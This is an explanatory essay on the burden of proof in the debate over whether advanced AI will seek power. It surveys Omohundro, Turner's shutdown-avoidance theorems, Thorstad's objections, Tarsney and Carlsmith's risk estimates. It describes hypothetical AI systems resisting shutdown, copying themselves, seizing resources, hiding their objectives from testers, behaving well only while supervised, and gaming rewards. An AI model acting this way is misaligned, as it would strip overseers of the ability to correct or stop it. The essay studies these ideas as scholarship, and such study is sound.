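# The burden of proof for claims that AI systems will seek power

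## What a burden of proof is and why this one is disputed

A burden of proof is a duty to give reasons or evidence for a position. If the side that bears the burden fails to do so, the other side's position stands. The idea is most familiar from the courtroom, but scientists, philosophers and politicians appeal to it too. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), people disagree about who bears the burden for the claim that advanced AI systems will seek power, perhaps to the point where humans lose control of their own future. Those who doubt the claim tend to ask for proof that AI will seek power, and those who take it seriously ask in reply for proof that it will not. Until one side can satisfy the other, a lot depends on whose position stands.

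Both demands appear in print. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* asks what would have to happen for extinction by a rogue AI to turn from a hypothetical threat into a realistic one. The essay considers such an extinction unlikely but not impossible. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, holds that the claim about power is strong and needs an equally strong argument. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead challenge people who expect alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what humans want) to succeed. They cite reasons to expect AI systems to seek power and a track record of alignment techniques that they find uninspiring.

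### The claim in dispute

Early versions of the claim concerned a maximizer, an idealized agent that always chooses what best achieves a fixed goal. If its goal is to prove a theorem, it will do better with more computers, and it cannot finish the proof if someone switches it off. Much the same is true if its goal is to make paperclips or cure a disease. The thesis of instrumental convergence, which generalizes from such cases, is that certain means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal, so agents will widely pursue them.

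Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, options or control. In this broad sense it is common and mostly harmless, and includes opening a savings account. The risk argument depends on the kind that disempowers humans. Thorstad complains that few proponents discuss at any length which notion of power they mean. The omission matters because evidence that would easily establish the mild kind may do very little to establish the severe kind.

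More recent versions of the argument concern systems that people train rather than idealized agents. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines misaligned behaviour in such systems as behaviour that designers did not intend and that arises from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, not misaligned. If a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns supplies only one of them during certain storms because of a flaw in its objectives, its behaviour is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but not yet power-seeking. It would become power-seeking if the system broke into outside computers to improve its planning, or resisted the engineers who tried to take the grid back.

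Carlsmith also requires strategic awareness, a system's ability to model its own situation and the effects of gaining or losing power. Roughly, a system has it if it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and if it uses those predictions when it plans. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game.

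### Three burdens

In this dispute, "burden of proof" refers to three duties, which apply to arguing in a debate, holding a belief and making a decision. A person can have one of these duties without the others, which is part of why the two sides so often talk past each other.

In a debate, the burden of proof is a duty to give other people reasons. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century writer on rhetoric, explained it through presumption. A supposition with a presumption in its favour need not be probable, but it "must stand good till some sufficient reason is adduced against it". *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, a philosophical paper, quotes Whately and also lists Nicholas Rescher and Douglas Walton among the theorists who hold that a speaker can discharge a burden, or shift it to an opponent, by giving an argument. The paper distinguishes this duty to provide evidence from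 a duty to possess it. A person can need grounds for a belief without having to defend it right now, just as a traveller needs a visa for the whole of a stay abroad but has to show it only at certain moments.

What a debater has to prove depends on what the debater asserts. Douglas Walton and Fabrizio Macagno, in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), distinguish a dispute, in which each party has a thesis to prove, from a dissent, in which one party has a thesis and the other only tries to cast doubt on it. A sceptic who says "you have not shown that AI will seek power" is in a dissent and can succeed by finding flaws in the other side's argument. A sceptic who says "AI will not seek power" is in a dispute and has to argue for that claim. Sceptics can easily move from the first statement to the second without noticing, and people who worry about AI can make a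 similar move from "you have not shown that it is safe" to "it is dangerous".

The evidential burden on a belief is the amount of evidence needed to move a credence, or degree of confidence, from the prior, which is the credence held before considering that evidence. Suppose someone's prior is 1 percent that a certain kind of AI system will seek power. To reach 50 percent, that person needs evidence 99 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who starts at 30 percent needs a factor of only about 2.3. This difference comes entirely from their priors, and each prior needs its own defence.

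*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* treats the burden on a belief as even wherever truth is the only aim, because whatever raises the probability that AI systems will seek power by ten points lowers the probability that they will not by the same ten points. A sceptic who argues that nobody has proved the claim still needs a reason to start with a credence near zero, and a believer who starts near one also needs a reason.

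The decision burden attaches to an action: who must show what before someone may build, release or restrict a thing. Here unevenness is normal. In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* the example is a man who has come to clean the gutters and wonders whether to climb an unfamiliar ladder. He should stay on the ground unless he has good evidence that the ladder is safe, and nobody has to show him that it is unsafe. A little decision theory gives the reason. Let *p* be the probability that the ladder is safe, *b* the value of clean gutters and *c* the cost of a fall. Climbing beats staying put only if

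*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If a fall is 99 times as bad as clean gutters are good, he needs to be more than 99 percent sure he won't fall. If a fall were only as bad as clean gutters are good, anything over 50 percent would be enough, and the burden would be even again.

Criminal courts work in a similar way. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and if it fails, the court acquits, even if the defence has offered no evidence of innocence. A juror may be right to acquit someone they think is probably guilty, because the court must protect people against wrongful punishment as well as decide whether the charge is true.

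Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to act. Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it must show the Food and Drug Administration that the medicine is safe for its intended use and provide substantial evidence, normally from controlled trials, that it works. Until then the medicine stays off the market, even if nobody has shown that it is harmful. This rule holds back some good medicines, just as the rule in criminal courts frees some guilty people. Lawmakers have accepted these errors so that fewer bad medicines are sold and fewer innocent people are convicted.

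The default, meaning what people believe or do until someone meets the burden, therefore differs between the two institutions. The accused goes free, while the drug stays off the market. Someone who compares an AI developer to a defendant will want the state to prove danger before it restricts anything, while someone who compares the developer to a drug company will want proof of safety before release. Their positions depend almost entirely on which comparison they choose, and neither comparison is evidence about how AI systems behave.

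### Who bears it, and how much is enough

A burden of proof must fall on someone, and it must come with a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence has to be to meet it. Walton and Macagno list the standards of American law from weakest to strongest: a scintilla of evidence, a preponderance of the evidence (the usual civil standard), clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt (the criminal standard). Two people can agree that the worried side must make its case and still disagree about whether it has done so, because one applies the civil standard and the other the criminal one.

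In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. Both estimates are far too low to prove on the balance of probabilities that the catastrophe will happen, but Carlsmith claimed only that the chance was "disturbingly substantive". Whether 10 percent is enough to justify a response depends on the response, since halting an industry requires stronger justification than funding a few more researchers.

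Argumentation theorists disagree about how far the legal model applies to cases like this one. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that their colleagues had borrowed the idea of a burden of proof from law too hastily. A court has to reach a practical decision, so it needs a threshold that the evidence must meet. In much ordinary discussion, people only want to raise or lower confidence in a claim. No particular threshold need matter then, and without one it is unclear what a person with the burden of proof has to show.

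Walton and Macagno reply that legal and everyday argument share a structure, and illustrate this with a case from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B opposes it. M will invest only on learning that the property is profitable. If A and B both stay silent, M keeps the money and B wins. Wigmore called A's position the "risk of nonpersuasion". The example is good, but it seems to me to help Hahn and Oaksford about as much as it hurts them, since the burden falls on A only because M must decide whether to act.

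The same reading applies to AI. If M is a legislature considering a ban, the ban's supporters are in A's position and lose if they persuade nobody. If M is a regulator that must license each new model, the developer is in that position. Walton and Macagno add that when people deliberate about what to do, no one bears a burden until somebody makes a proposal and others ask for its defence. This applies both to a proposal to release a system and to a proposal to pause research.

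### From a derivation to a question of evidence

The support needed to meet the burden depends on the kind of claim. Some claims about power-seeking are analytic, meaning here that they follow from the definition of a maximizer plus formal assumptions, without observation of a real system. The proponent of an analytic claim meets the burden by setting out the derivation. An opponent then has to find a bad step or deny that the assumptions fit. Settling an empirical claim requires observing real systems, since no derivation can do it.

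Calling the early arguments analytic is a simplification, because their proponents hedged. Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described the drives of advanced AI systems as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2013), in *rational agents have universal drives*, derived the wish for resources from the maximization of expected utility (the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probability). That is about as close to a pure derivation as this literature comes, yet he still spoke of tendencies. The definition of a maximizer cannot settle whether designers will try to counteract a tendency or whether they will succeed.

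The philosopher Nick Bostrom was similarly careful in 2012. In the passage that Thorstad quotes, Bostrom wrote that attaining certain instrumental values would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and inferred that many intelligent agents are "likely" to pursue those values. This inference moves from what would be useful to what agents will do. Later theorems about power-seeking made part of the reasoning exact, but applying them to a given trained system still requires showing that it satisfies their assumptions.

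Carlsmith sensibly separates the conceptual claim from the empirical one. He writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", but that instrumental convergence is "not a conceptual claim, but rather an empirical claim". His example of an electricity grid system shows how both can be true. One can describe, without contradiction, a system that plans cleverly to send electricity to the wrong town but never considers plans that involve gaining power. Training might favour such systems, since developers will presumably penalize any power-seeking that they see. Carlsmith doubts that this will be easy, because the system would have to understand that power would help it and yet consistently ignore that fact, which he calls "a delicate dance". How difficult this is in practice is an empirical question about training.

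Between Omohundro's first paper and Carlsmith's report, machine learning became the main way to build AI, and the argument changed with it. Carlsmith tried to avoid relying on utility maximization. He relied instead on strategic awareness and planning based on a model of the world, and he required only that a system fit this description closely enough for it to predict the system's behaviour. He does not regard this as a new argument. He thinks the central claim of the case for AI risk has stayed fairly constant, namely that capable agents with problematic objectives would have incentives to disempower humans, though some critics say the case has drifted over the years.

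Even if he is right about the main point, the burden has changed. Someone arguing about a maximizer stipulates its goal and its single-mindedness. With a trained system, someone has to find out what objectives the training produced, how consistently the system pursues them, and what it does when power would help. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reflects this change, with a section on the evidence for power-seeking and a conclusion on how strong that evidence currently is. Thorstad, a sceptic, similarly holds that the argument cannot work without substantive assumptions about how a system learns and what environment it trains in.

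This means that people who worry that AI systems will seek power can no longer rest their case on the definition of an agent. Sceptics gain less from a gap in the derivation than it may appear, because failing to prove that AI systems will seek power doesn't show that they won't.

### Whether to drop the phrase

Some people would rather stop talking about burdens of proof. They object that "the burden is on you" ends conversations, since it implies that one side has nothing to do, and that it hides an assumption about what AI should be compared to. Someone who puts the burden on those who want to pause AI development has already classed AI with ordinary new technologies, most of which nobody paused, while someone who puts it on the developers may be thinking of something more like an approaching asteroid. The objectors would have each side say "my prior is such-and-such, and here is why",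 so that others can see the comparison and dispute it.

For beliefs, this seems right, or nearly so. If both sides bear the same evidential burden and differ only in their priors, stating a prior conveys everything that "the burden is on you" was meant to convey, and it invites a reply. This doesn't guarantee progress, but it at least shows both sides what they disagree about.

Decisions are harder to treat this way. A prior of 10 percent is not enough to decide whether to release a system, because the decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as with the ladder. A single person who had all the numbers could work out the best action without mentioning a burden. A legislature or a company is rarely in that position, because its members disagree about the probabilities and about how bad the mistakes would be, and they still disagree when they have to act. They need a default,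 preferably one that everybody knows in advance. The precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proven a serious harm, is one way to choose it. Leaving developers free until someone demonstrates danger is another. Declining to choose does not avoid the problem, since a company with a finished model will either release it or hold it back while the argument continues.

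## How power-seeking was derived from maximization, and what the derivation leaves open

The first people who tried to meet the burden of proof did so by derivation. They started from a system that pursues a goal, worked out what would help it, and concluded that it would gather resources and avoid being turned off. Since 2008 several people have made the steps more exact, which has also made it easier to see what the mathematics does not prove.

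### From a goal to a wish for resources

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short 2008 presentation, Omohundro (2009) argues that even a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless its designers took great care. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and he applies the argument to such systems however they are built, including neural networks and theorem provers.

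Omohundro begins with self-improvement. A system that makes its own algorithms more efficient will do better at its goal from then on, so it has a strong reason to change itself. But a careless change could alter the goal, so the system also has reason to study itself closely and make its goal explicit. He doubts that barriers would keep a system from changing itself for long, because a capable system would treat a barrier as one more problem to solve.

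The next step comes from economics, where a utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. As Omohundro presents the expected utility theorem, an agent must behave as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A self-improving system could look for all its weaknesses in advance and remove them, so it would come to resemble the rational agent of economic theory.

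Omohundro derives several drives from this. The system will protect its utility function, because a future version with different goals would not serve its present ones. He allows a few exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a taste for revenge to deter attackers. The system will also protect itself, because a chess robot can't play chess once it is turned off. And it will try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. If its utility function covers only chess, it has no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

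The step from economics is the weakest. Even if inconsistent preferences waste resources, that does not show that real systems will get rid of them, and Omohundro himself adds the condition that doing so must not take too many resources. The philosopher Adam Bales examined this step in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), which Thorstad cites for the point that advanced AI may not be well modelled as an expected-utility maximizer. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the case that AI will seek power and uses expected-utility maximization throughout, but he too doubts that enough optimization turns any agent into a maximizer. Even perfect consistency would not establish that an agent will seek power, because a consistent agent could rank being switched off on request above everything else.

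Philosophers dispute at least one of the drives even for ideally rational agents. The peer-reviewed paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. Its argument is roughly that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal, so it is hard to say which of its goals it has failed to serve.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

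Thorstad separates two claims in the thesis of Nick Bostrom's *The superintelligent will* (2012). The first, Goal Realization, is that attaining any of several values, such as survival or resources, would make an agent's final goal more likely to be realized, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values.

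A maximizer with a single goal has little reason not to seek power that would help it reach that goal, since nothing else matters to it. An agent with several goals may behave differently. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

Goal Pursuit is still too weak for the risk argument because it leaves open how much power agents would pursue. Most people want a salary, for example, but few would rob a bank to get money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad therefore adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such values to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

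The bank example shows that an agent won't always pursue what would be useful to it. It cannot show how often this would be true of AI systems, because people who worry about these systems suspect that they may lack the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank.

### The theorem about optimal policies

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed the informal argument mathematically. They used finite Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. The model has a finite number of states, each with its own reward. In every state the agent chooses an action, and the next state depends on that action and sometimes partly on chance. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, with values closer to 1 giving them more weight. A policy is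 a rule that gives an action for each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as the environment allows.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it in a state *s*, they take the highest discounted total of reward that an agent could collect from *s* onwards, written *V*(*s*), and average over the reward functions *R* that the agent might have:

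Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over *R* of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

They subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over the state it already occupies. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. In a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, it receives the same reward at every step, and its power is 1/2, the average value of one such number. In a state where it can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there, it can pick the better of two rewards. Its power is 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

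These figures depend on how one draws the rewards. If only the shutdown state carried a reward, shutdown would be the most powerful position. To get a more general result, Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" in terms of a reward function's permutations, which are all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every starting reward function, it is strictly more likely to be optimal under at least as many permutations as the other is.

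The proof considers a fork where the options on the right include a relabelled copy of everything on the left, plus something extra. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right strictly better. Each reward function that favours left is therefore paired with a different one that favours right, so at least as many reward functions favour right as left.

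Shutdown fits this pattern because it is usually a single state with no way out, while an agent that stays on can often reach many others. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the rules of movement but dropping the usual score. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in one final state, but if the player avoids the ghost, thousands of long-run patterns remain possible. An agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time therefore avoids the ghost under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the real score.

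The result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which the move towards more power is a detour. With random rewards of the kind just described, that move is optimal with probability 1/3, against 2/3 for the move towards less power. This can happen because their measure of power is an average, which a few very good outcomes can raise without making the move optimal in most cases.

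### A count with four end states

A small example shows what "most" means. A system can end up in any one of four states and stay there permanently. It is off in one state and running in the other three. Each state has a different reward: 1, 2, 3 or 4. The system maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes to the state with the reward of 4.

There are 24 permutations of the rewards (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The largest reward, 4, falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on a state in which the system keeps running in the other 18. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for three quarters of the permutations. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, would give the same fraction. With 99 running states instead of three, the fraction would be 99 percent.

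If we replace the shutdown state with ten harmless end states, such as ten ways of counting sheep inside a sealed simulation, there are thirteen end states, each with a different reward. The highest reward now falls on a harmless state in 10/13 of the permutations, or about 77 percent, whereas before it fell on one of the other three states in most permutations. Yet the system is no better trained than before and could do just as much harm in those three states.

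Both figures are shares of reward functions, and neither depends on how a system acquired its reward function. Suppose a developer trains a thousand systems for the four-state case, and 950 of them have their highest reward on shutdown. Then 95 percent of the systems will go to the shutdown state, but avoiding shutdown will still be optimal for three quarters of the permutations. That fraction is also three quarters if a careless developer produces a thousand systems that all prefer to keep running.

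Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their vote gives each permutation equal weight, though people may be more likely to specify some than others. They think that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking in these environments. But we do know that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage the bad kind of power-seeking. They may well be right, but this is a claim about design and training, which the theorem does not cover.

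Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that their setting is idealized, since in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole situation, and learned policies are rarely optimal. They say their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. After a conference accepted the paper in 2021, they added a note that optimal policies "can be qualitatively divorced from real-world learned policies".

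### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Even for an agent that satisfied every assumption, the derivation so far shows only a tendency to avoid shutdown. To connect this tendency to human disempowerment, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1. They say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower others.

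Thorstad calls this gap "premise shifting". In his view, resistance to shutdown belongs to a later stage of the risk argument, where it answers the objection that humans could simply turn a dangerous system off. It does not show that the system would be dangerous in the first place. Power as Turner and colleagues define it makes an agent better able to achieve its goals, which could be as harmless as saving the whales or drinking green tea.

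He is right about the gap, but the theorem covers more than his description suggests, because it applies to the permutations of every reward function, including harmless ones. If real systems resembled these optimal agents, people would have trouble correcting even a system with fairly innocent aims. That would be a real loss of control, but it would fall far short of a catastrophe.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow disputes one possible way to close the gap, which is to argue that an agent keeps the most options open when humans cannot interfere. According to Thorstad, Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may favour choices that leave options open, but points out that disempowering humans could close options off, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent may also prefer to keep an option without trying to make it as secure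 as possible. Gallow concludes that showing that agents will seek power in a troubling sense requires substantive assumptions about what those agents are like and what they want.

### The trouble with counting states

The ten sheep-counting states are a small version of an example that Thorstad calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move from any state in the network to any other, but it can never return to the outside world. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal. Thorstad argues that if defenders of the theorem accept this implication, they have found an easy safety measure, because developers could teach their systems about Dreamland. If they instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly, they can no longer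 argue from the number of states that shutdown is unattractive.

Dreamland is not very convincing as an engineering proposal. A system with goals in the outside world would presumably have no use for a thousand ways of counting sheep, so adding more would not attract it. But Thorstad expects this reply, and it weakens the argument for power-seeking that it is meant to defend. If the system's choice depends on which differences between states it cares about, counting the states no longer shows whether it would avoid shutdown. It might still do so because its particular goal requires it to keep working, but we would have to know the goal to tell.

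### What training would have to produce

Thorstad's last objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so the values it would have under a permutation don't affect its behaviour. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers he would rob her, but it does not follow that he only narrowly escaped being a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, three quarters of the permutations favour a crime, just as three quarters favoured avoiding shutdown in the four-state example, but he is no more likely to commit one.

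This is the most damaging of the three objections because it removes the link between the count and any prediction about a given system. At best, a count of permutations is a starting point for someone who knows nothing about how the system acquired its values. Thorstad goes further and suggests that a superintelligent system would need only imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data to see that accepting shutdown is better than disempowering humanity. But the system might see this and still not care. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis describes this possibility, holding roughly that an agent's intelligence has no intrinsic relationship to its final goals. Whether training gives AI systems values as dependable as those that upbringing gives most people is an empirical question, and Thorstad assumes in his analogy that it does.

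Later theorems move closer to trained systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. The decision procedure only has to be "retargetable", which means, roughly, that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Many procedures qualify, including some that learn from experience, and the paper applies the result to learned policies in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. This answers the objection that real systems are not perfect maximizers, but not the objection about weights, because someone still has to find out which settings training tends to produce.

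In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who worked at the AI company DeepMind, account for training directly. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these goals. They then place the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

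The four-state example illustrates why the training data matter. If the system never met any of the four end states in training, all 24 permutations remain compatible with what it learned. If one also treats them as equally likely, the earlier figure of three quarters becomes a probability. If training included shutdown and gave it the highest reward, only 6 permutations remain, and all of them favour shutting down. If training gave shutdown a lower reward, every remaining permutation favours avoiding it.

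Krakovna and Kramar come closer than Turner and colleagues to meeting the burden of proof, because their result concerns an agent that has been trained. Researchers could also test their assumptions by checking whether trained systems learn anything that deserves to be called a goal, and whether that goal is as undetermined in new situations as the proof requires. Developers can also change the training data, and some will certainly try to include cases of shutdown.

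In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner himself disputes Zack M. Davis's remark that instrumental convergence is "a fact about reality", about the space of possible plans, and not about AI psychology. He argues that anyone who predicts bad outcomes has to take a stance on how AI will tend to select plans. Two systems might face the same task and the same possible plans, but one chooses whichever plan is most likely to succeed, while the other discards every plan that involves deceiving people and takes the best of the rest. The world determines how much success the second system gives up, but only facts about the systems determine which of them will deceive anyone. Turner rejects one way of arguing that advanced AI is dangerous, without concluding that it is safe.

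### When the thesis predicts best

Tarsney makes the most careful attempt to say what remains true. He drops the Markov model and considers an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility, but its utility function may rank the outcomes in any way. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random. He requires only that the draw favour no outcome in advance, exclude no range of utility functions, and have zero probability of making the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

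On his account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another offers and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the better position extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Survival usually has this advantage over destruction, since an agent that survives could still do nothing.

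Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney grants that his first results are fairly elementary, but he draws a consequence from them that matters for risk. An agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will make some sacrifice, or accept some chance of a bad outcome, to reach it.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what a random agent is more likely to do. Suppose there are four outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3. In position B, it can raise one outcome of its choice to probability 1/2, leaving each of the others with probability 1/6. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, expects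 1 in position A and 5/6 in position B. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, expects 1/3 in position A and 1/2 in position B. Which position a random agent will probably prefer depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we cannot determine that without knowing something about agents' goals.

The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximizer could prefer another position to absolute power, whatever its goal. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so the thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of getting it, unless the attempt would require giving up a lot or their prospects are already very good without it. Tarsney thinks the thesis may have relatively little predictive value in a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest cannot hope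 for total control and pursuing power is risky.

A sceptic can fairly say that no AI system has yet had a realistic chance of near-absolute power, so a general argument from convergence predicts little about how today's systems behave. For the same reason, good behaviour in systems that could gain little by seeking power is weak evidence of how systems would behave if they could gain almost everything.

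Tarsney also leaves open the possibility that an agent could be averse to power-seeking itself. Nor does one agent's power have to come at another's expense. If friends are ordering pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Conflict begins when agents want different things and will not defer to one another. Above all, Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble randomly generated ones, and he is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophic risk.

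### The premises that remain

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) sets out three claims that an argument about trained systems has to defend. The claims are that many goals give reasons to seek power, that training would reinforce such goals, and that misaligned systems with general, human-level abilities could gain control of key levers of power. The reasoning for the second claim is a series of predictions about trained systems. A system whose goals give it reasons to seek power would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. It would therefore earn high rewards in training, which would strengthen the goals that led it to behave well. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more openly.

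Taken together with the objections above, these claims leave someone who expects catastrophic power-seeking with the following to show:

- Training produces systems that have goals about the world and pursue them consistently enough for the theory of maximizers to predict what they do.
- Despite developers' efforts, a substantial share of these systems end up with goals that power would serve.
- Those goals persist in situations that training did not cover, including situations where a system could avoid shutdown or escape supervision.
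- The systems have no other values or constraints that reliably outweigh the usefulness of power, as honesty or concern for others does in most people.
- Some of them would pursue power far enough to disempower humans, and would not stop at the modest amounts that most tasks require.
- At least one such system will have a realistic chance of gaining that much power, at a cost low enough to make the attempt worthwhile, before people detect the problem and correct it.

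## How the structure of the argument assigns the burden

Someone who has to establish several claims in a row is at a disadvantage, even if each claim is fairly plausible. Suppose a person gives each of four claims about advanced AI a probability of one half, assuming the earlier ones are true. If a catastrophe requires all four to be true, its probability is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 6 percent. If avoiding a catastrophe requires all four to be true, the probability of catastrophe is about 94 percent. The person is equally unsure of each claim in both cases, so whether safety or disaster looks like the default depends on which one requires all four claims.

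Some people who write about AI risk start by listing what would have to be true for AI to disempower humanity, while others start with what would have to be true for humanity to survive.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith argues from six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
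|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that plan and have strategic awareness. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
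| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent and would add one or two percentage points for scenarios that do not fit every premise. When he raised his total to more than 10 percent in 2022, he gave no new figures for the individual premises in his note. He kept the same six premises in a shorter version for the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. He announced that version in 2023, and Thorstad cites it as a 2025 chapter.

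The figures are rough. With low and high estimates for each premise, Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his own best guess varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the report in the Alignment Newsletter, filled in his own numbers before seeing Carlsmith's. He got 3 percent, then raised it to about 4 percent after deciding that his estimate for the fourth premise was too low.

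The first premise replaces the maximizer of earlier arguments with a system that outperforms the best humans at some task that brings power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that plans with strategic awareness. Unlike the definition of a maximizer, this description doesn't specify the system's objectives or how single-mindedly it pursues them. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to expect bad objectives, which the third premise must supply.

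That premise compares the difficulty of building a system that doesn't seek power in unintended ways with the difficulty of building a flawed one that still looks good enough to deploy. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever situation it faced. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and they can limit its abilities and monitor it. He thinks ordinary testing would reveal many problems in a flawed system, though the system might hide its objectives, or a company under competitive pressure might release it knowing the risk. He was unsure how these considerations balance, and settled on a 40 percent probability for the premise.

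Someone who is certain of the first, second and last premises but accepts Carlsmith's numbers for the other three would reach an overall probability of only about 10 percent (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4). To reach a much higher probability, they would need more confidence that alignment is hard, that its failures would do great damage, or that the damage would grow into disempowerment.

### How misaligned a system would have to be

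Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. If a system valued people drinking green tea slightly more than it should, it would be misaligned, but nobody would be in danger. He grants that developers will build systems with small faults of this kind, but he thinks the argument needs much worse faults, and he describes two. In catastrophic underweighting, a system sees far less wrong with some kinds of human disempowerment than it should. In rapid swamping, a system cares so much about another goal that an achievable amount of success would outweigh the harm of disempowering people.

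Those who expect such severe faults often cite failures in training. Developers may reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In one of Thorstad's examples, a system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top when released. It learned to stand the red brick on end instead. A system may also learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Another system learned to open chests with keys, but when placed where there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

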